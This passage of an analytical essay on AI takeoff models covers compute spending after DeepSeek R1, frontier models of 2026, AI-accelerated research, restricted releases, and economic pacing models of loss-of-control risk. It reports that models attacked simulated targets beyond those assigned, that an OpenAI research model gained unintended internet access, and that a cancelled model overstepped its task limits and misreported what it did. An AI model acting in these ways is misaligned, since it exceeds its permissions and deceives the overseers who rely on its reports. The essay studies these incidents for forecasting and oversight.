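On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier, so the shares fell when investors paid attention to the algorithm rather than when it appeared.

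Large companies announced the following plans in the same few weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft: about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June |
| 20 January | *DeepSeek releases R1* |
| 21 January | OpenAI and partners: up to $500 billion over four years for the Stargate data centres |
| 24 January | Meta: $60–65 billion of capital spending in 2025 |
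| 27 January | *Nvidia's shares fall 17%* |
| 4 February | Alphabet: about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025 |
| 6 February | Amazon: about $100 billion of capital spending in 2025 |

None of these companies announced a spending cut in response to R1. Alphabet planned to spend well above what analysts had expected, which was under $60 billion. At first sight, a cheaper algorithm was followed by more spending on compute.

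### Rebound, or plans already made?

On the day of the fall, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that people would use much more AI as it became cheaper. He referred to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. This rebound argument depends on how strongly demand responds to price.

Suppose a new algorithm cuts the compute for each task by a factor of ten, and the price per task falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 in size, customers buy about 3.2 times as many tasks and total compute falls by 68%. At an elasticity of 1, total compute stays the same. At 1.5, customers buy about 32 times as many tasks and total compute more than triples. Greater efficiency therefore raises total compute only if the elasticity is above 1.

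Reasoning models add a second effect, because customers can use the saving to buy longer answers as well as more of them. If each token takes a tenth of the compute but each task uses 20 times as many tokens, total compute doubles even if the number of tasks stays the same. An efficiency gain can therefore raise total compute even when the elasticity for the number of tasks is below 1.

The rival explanation is that the companies had already made their plans. Microsoft announced its figure before R1 came out, and Stargate was announced one day after the release, too soon for R1 to have prompted it. Meta's announcement came within four days of the release. Alphabet and Amazon had about two weeks, but companies order chips, land and power many months ahead, and both had been increasing their spending in 2024. Alphabet planned to spend more than analysts had forecast, but that doesn't show that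 it had recently changed its plan.

This explanation fits the dates better. The announcements are good evidence that R1 didn't cause an immediate collapse in compute spending, but very weak evidence that it caused an increase. Executives who had just committed tens of billions of dollars also had an obvious reason to endorse the rebound argument.

Later changes to the plans are more informative. The four companies planned to spend roughly $320 billion in total, and they spent about $410 billion in 2025. The comparison is loose because Microsoft's figure covers a different twelve months, but the difference suggests that the companies raised their plans during the year. Cheaper reasoning could have contributed by making AI more widely useful. Growing revenue, competition or optimism could also have contributed, and the totals are not enough to separate these causes.

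### Which changes came directly from the method

The clearest common shock was to training efficiency and demand for inference compute. The training that produced o1 made it more capable for a given amount of pre-training and, from the day of release, made each of its answers use more compute. Neither change had to wait for new revenue or new chips. But the training didn't itself increase the supply of compute, so a takeoff model that multiplied the stock of chips in September 2024 would be wrong.

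The growth of coding agents looks mostly like propagation. Better models made coding products worth building, and the products' success then gave laboratories money and a reason to train models for programming. Checkable rewards also favoured coding directly, so part of the growth may come from the original shock. DeepSeek spread the method further by publishing it with R1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

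For capital spending in early 2025, coincidence is the best explanation. Any effect of reasoning models on later budgets would be propagation, through revenue or investors' expectations. Testing this would require the budgets companies had drawn up before R1, with dated revisions and the reasons for them. It would also require each laboratory's monthly compute use for training, experiments and inference, and the compute used per completed task rather than per token. A modeller could then check whether compute use grew faster for tasks that gained a lot from reasoning than for tasks that gained little.

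## Frontier models of 2026: capability rose while release was restricted

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, capability and deployment rise together, so a laboratory with a better model would sell it and use the money to train the next one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built their most capable models so far but limited who could use them. OpenAI also stopped training for a time and cancelled a planned release.

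### Were Mythos Preview and Astra discontinuities?

The models most likely to represent a jump in capability that year were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers in September. Astra was close to the trend on the broadest measure, the Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch AI scored it at 167, 17 points above GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the trend accounts for about 15 of those points, and the other two equal about seven weeks of progress. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a 140-point lead.

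Mythos Preview is harder to judge because METR's tests had too few long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts its time horizon at at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. If the horizon doubles roughly every four months, it grows from 12 to 16 hours in less than two. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a step change at Mythos, although he is sceptical of that reading.

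Some narrower tests moved much further.

| Measure | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% |
| Simulated cyberattack beyond the assigned targets | 6.3% of runs (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 29.2% of runs |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best model scored 0.5%. At the average pace between March and July, the gain from Opus 5 to Astra would have taken about four and a half months. It took six weeks, so Astra arrived roughly three months ahead of that pace. The test is only half a year old, so its record is too short to give meaning to a jump equivalent to ten years of progress.

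The result also depended on the harness, the software that presents the puzzles and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33 that separated Astra from Opus 5 on the standard one. Comparing Opus 5's 30% with Astra's 99.9% would therefore attribute to the model a gain that came from the harness.

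The cyber figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and were reported in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Nobody had asked the models to attack the extra targets, so the figures reflect the models' tendencies as well as their abilities. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) had already placed recent models above the earlier trend on cyber tasks.

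### Why one score can jump while the index stays on trend

A test score usually follows an S-shaped curve as models improve. It stays near zero while the tasks are too hard, climbs, and flattens near 100%. The climb is short if all the tasks are about equally hard. In the invented example below, each index point raises the odds of success by 65% on one test and by 5% on another.

| Capability index | Test with a steep curve | Test with a shallow curve |
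|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.7% | 38% |
| 155 | 8% | 44% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 165 | 92% | 56% |
| 170 | 99% | 62% |

When capability grows at a constant 14 points a year, the score on the steep test rises from 8% to 92% in under nine months. A broad index combines many tests whose scores rise at different times, so the sharp rises largely average out.

Long tasks produce a similar effect. If a cyberattack needs ten steps and every one must succeed, a model that manages each step 76% of the time will complete about 6% of attacks. A model that manages each step 88% of the time will complete about 28%, and this increase is close to the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The ten steps are an assumption, but the example shows how a moderate gain in reliability could produce most of a large jump in completed attacks.

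Developers can also train a model heavily for one skill. A big gain on one test then adds little to an index built from dozens of tests. The gain still matters if the skill is dangerous, because a company deciding whether to release a model has to consider its most dangerous ability as well as its average ability. A takeoff model that includes only average ability would predict an ordinary release in this case.

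### Faster research inside the laboratories

Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share doesn't measure how much faster the research went. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below a factor of 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low.

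By November, the best outside estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the measured speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

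METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, which is a form of propagation inside a company. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI added about 0.7, and the pace without it would have been around 1.2.

The estimate depends heavily on choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 for different treatments of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied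 that the details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the speed-up was hard to quantify exactly.

A doubling at Anthropic is compatible with a steady trend on Epoch AI's index, because the index tracks the best public models from every company, and one company can speed up while it catches up with or overtakes others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains that METR's data also included three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and hadn't released. If those models are as good as their scores suggest, the public trend lags behind the models Anthropic already has.

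Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal polls, where users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording (METR, 2026). Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it could still be consistent with a doubling. If research labour and experimental compute start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, twelve times the labour on the same chips raises research effort to only 1.8 times its original level.

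OpenAI shows less sign of acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to reach that level, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating covers what the model could do, not how fast OpenAI's research is moving. The evidence for a faster research loop therefore comes mainly from one company.

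### Revenue grew faster than the number of users

Sales grew despite restrictions on the most capable models. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it reached $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025. These numbers come from the company's share-sale prospectus, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Second-quarter revenue was about 2.4 times first-quarter revenue.

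Adoption spread much more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose by about a fifth in eight months, from 18% to 22%, on the same US Census question. The Census counts a firm once whether it buys a single subscription or runs thousands of coding agents, so it misses heavier use by firms that already use AI.

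Heavier use seems to explain a large part of Anthropic's growth. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Over the same period, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Anyone building a takeoff model with a single deployment variable would have to choose between a series that grew 14-fold in a year and one that grew by a fifth in eight months.

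Total revenue can accelerate without any event causing it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, which starts with 10% of total revenue, grows tenfold every year, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up.

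Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Restricted access might have contributed, but so might a chip shortage, competition or the difficulty of repeating the second quarter's growth.

### Greater capability, narrower access

Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is open to all users but has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need the model's abilities in those fields for beneficial work have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports that government directives had forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier models from both lines.

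OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. Both companies expanded deployment for most uses but reduced it, or never began it, for the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI also suspended training and internal use of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained unintended internet access. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had tightened security and barred internet access. Even if all progress had stopped for those 11 days, at a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index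 the loss would have been 0.4 points, too little to show up in any model's score.

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of greater capability without deployment. People expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but held it back because, in tests, it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks or communicate well about what it had done.

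However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after that decision. It also has a Critical cyber rating, yet ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can use it. OpenAI says it beats GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A dangerous capability alone therefore didn't prevent release. OpenAI cancelled the model it couldn't keep within bounds and released a later one with more monitoring and stricter filters.

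### A negative link in a takeoff model

These events resemble a common shock that has opposite effects on capability and deployment. A more capable model speeds up research as soon as the laboratory starts using it, but within weeks it can also lead to a restricted release or a pause. A simulation that draws fast capability growth together with fast deployment would miss the second effect.

The invented two-driver matrix from the discussion of feedback loops can include restricted release, which would weaken the link from better algorithms to additional compute. That link was +0.4% in the earlier example, and regulation or lost sales could make it negative. The other three numbers stay the same in this version.

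| Effect of 1% better algorithms on yearly additions to compute | Dominant eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| +0.4% | 1.00 |
| +0.1% | 0.86 |
| none | 0.80 |
| −0.1% | 0.70 |

With the link at +0.4, the two drivers could only just sustain their growth rates, and in the other rows their growth slows. But the result depends on the strength of research feedback inside the laboratory, which is 0.8 in the matrix. If it were 1.1, the eigenvalue would be 1.05 even with the link at −0.1, and progress would keep accelerating although better models reduced investment in chips.

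A constant elasticity also poorly describes what happened in 2026, because OpenAI's restrictions began abruptly and then eased as it added safeguards. A modeller could instead give each system a risk level that rises with capability and falls with safety work, and allow release or further training only while that level is below some limit. In that model, better safety research would shorten the restrictions.

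### Gan's pacing models

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a limit of this kind into a takeoff model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a laboratory from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard, or chance of an irreversible loss of control, is:

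hazard = (danger of operating the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Pausing capability research removes the second danger but not the first. Under a risk ceiling, the laboratory advances only as fast as the ceiling allows and moves the compute this frees into safety research. Greater capability therefore slows training directly.

Most of the numbers are assumptions or come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. At full speed, the passage takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research and 5% to safety. Quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. Gan presents this as a scenario and doesn't estimate the risk from data.

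In the scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all compute devoted to it. Gan allows 30 months in total, because a rival could catch up if development took more than a year longer than at full speed. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit. He notes that nobody has measured that productivity.

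A delay matters little in this model because compute keeps growing. A laboratory that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan leaves out the effect of customers' money and investors' confidence on the supply of chips, which matters for joint movement. If the delay reduced sales and compute only doubled during that year, the same path would need a quarter of the chips. If compute didn't grow, it would still need half.

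Gan's equations also leave out the restriction that OpenAI and Anthropic used most, which was holding a model back from the public. In the equations, customers always get the quality of the newest model and the hazard doesn't depend on how many people use it, so holding a model back would hurt customers without making anyone safer. To represent 2026, a modeller would need separate capability levels for the best internal model and the best public one.

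Competition makes restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common limit on research. The 18 months is an input, because Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories choose to spend half their compute on research. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the assumed 75% risk. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow only part of the way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position, that the company will slow development only if the whole industry does.

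A long pause would also create a hardware overhang. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that stop capability research while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, so each side would have less time to respond to cheating. Under Gan's assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. OpenAI's 11-day pause created almost no overhang, since a stock of chips growing at that rate increases by only about 4% in 11 days.

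### Internal use can continue without public release

The main reason these restrictions might not slow takeoff is that a laboratory can use a model it doesn't sell. Unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration measured at Anthropic. The company says AI now writes more than 90% of its code under engineers' supervision, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*. Having fewer customers would also leave more chips for research, at least until lost revenue began to matter. Public deployment could then fall while capability takeoff sped up.

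OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can restrict internal use too, but it lasted only 11 days. For a longer restriction, Gan considers a rule from the AI Futures Project under which researchers may use only models at least nine months old. In his scenario, the newest model at the end of an 18-month takeoff makes research ten times as fast as at the start. By Gan's formula, a model from nine months earlier would make it only about 1.5 times as fast as at the start. The rule would slow research most late in takeoff, when research is fastest, although the slower research would also change the course of the takeoff.

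Monitoring could be difficult when developers keep their best models internal, because public releases alone don't show what those models can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

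Money limits how long a laboratory can rely on internal use. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, so it could lose the sales from one model without running short of chips. But Kahawatungu puts Anthropic's named compute contracts at roughly $637 billion, nearly five times those reserves. To pay for these contracts, Anthropic must keep selling capable models or persuade investors that it will eventually be able to sell them.
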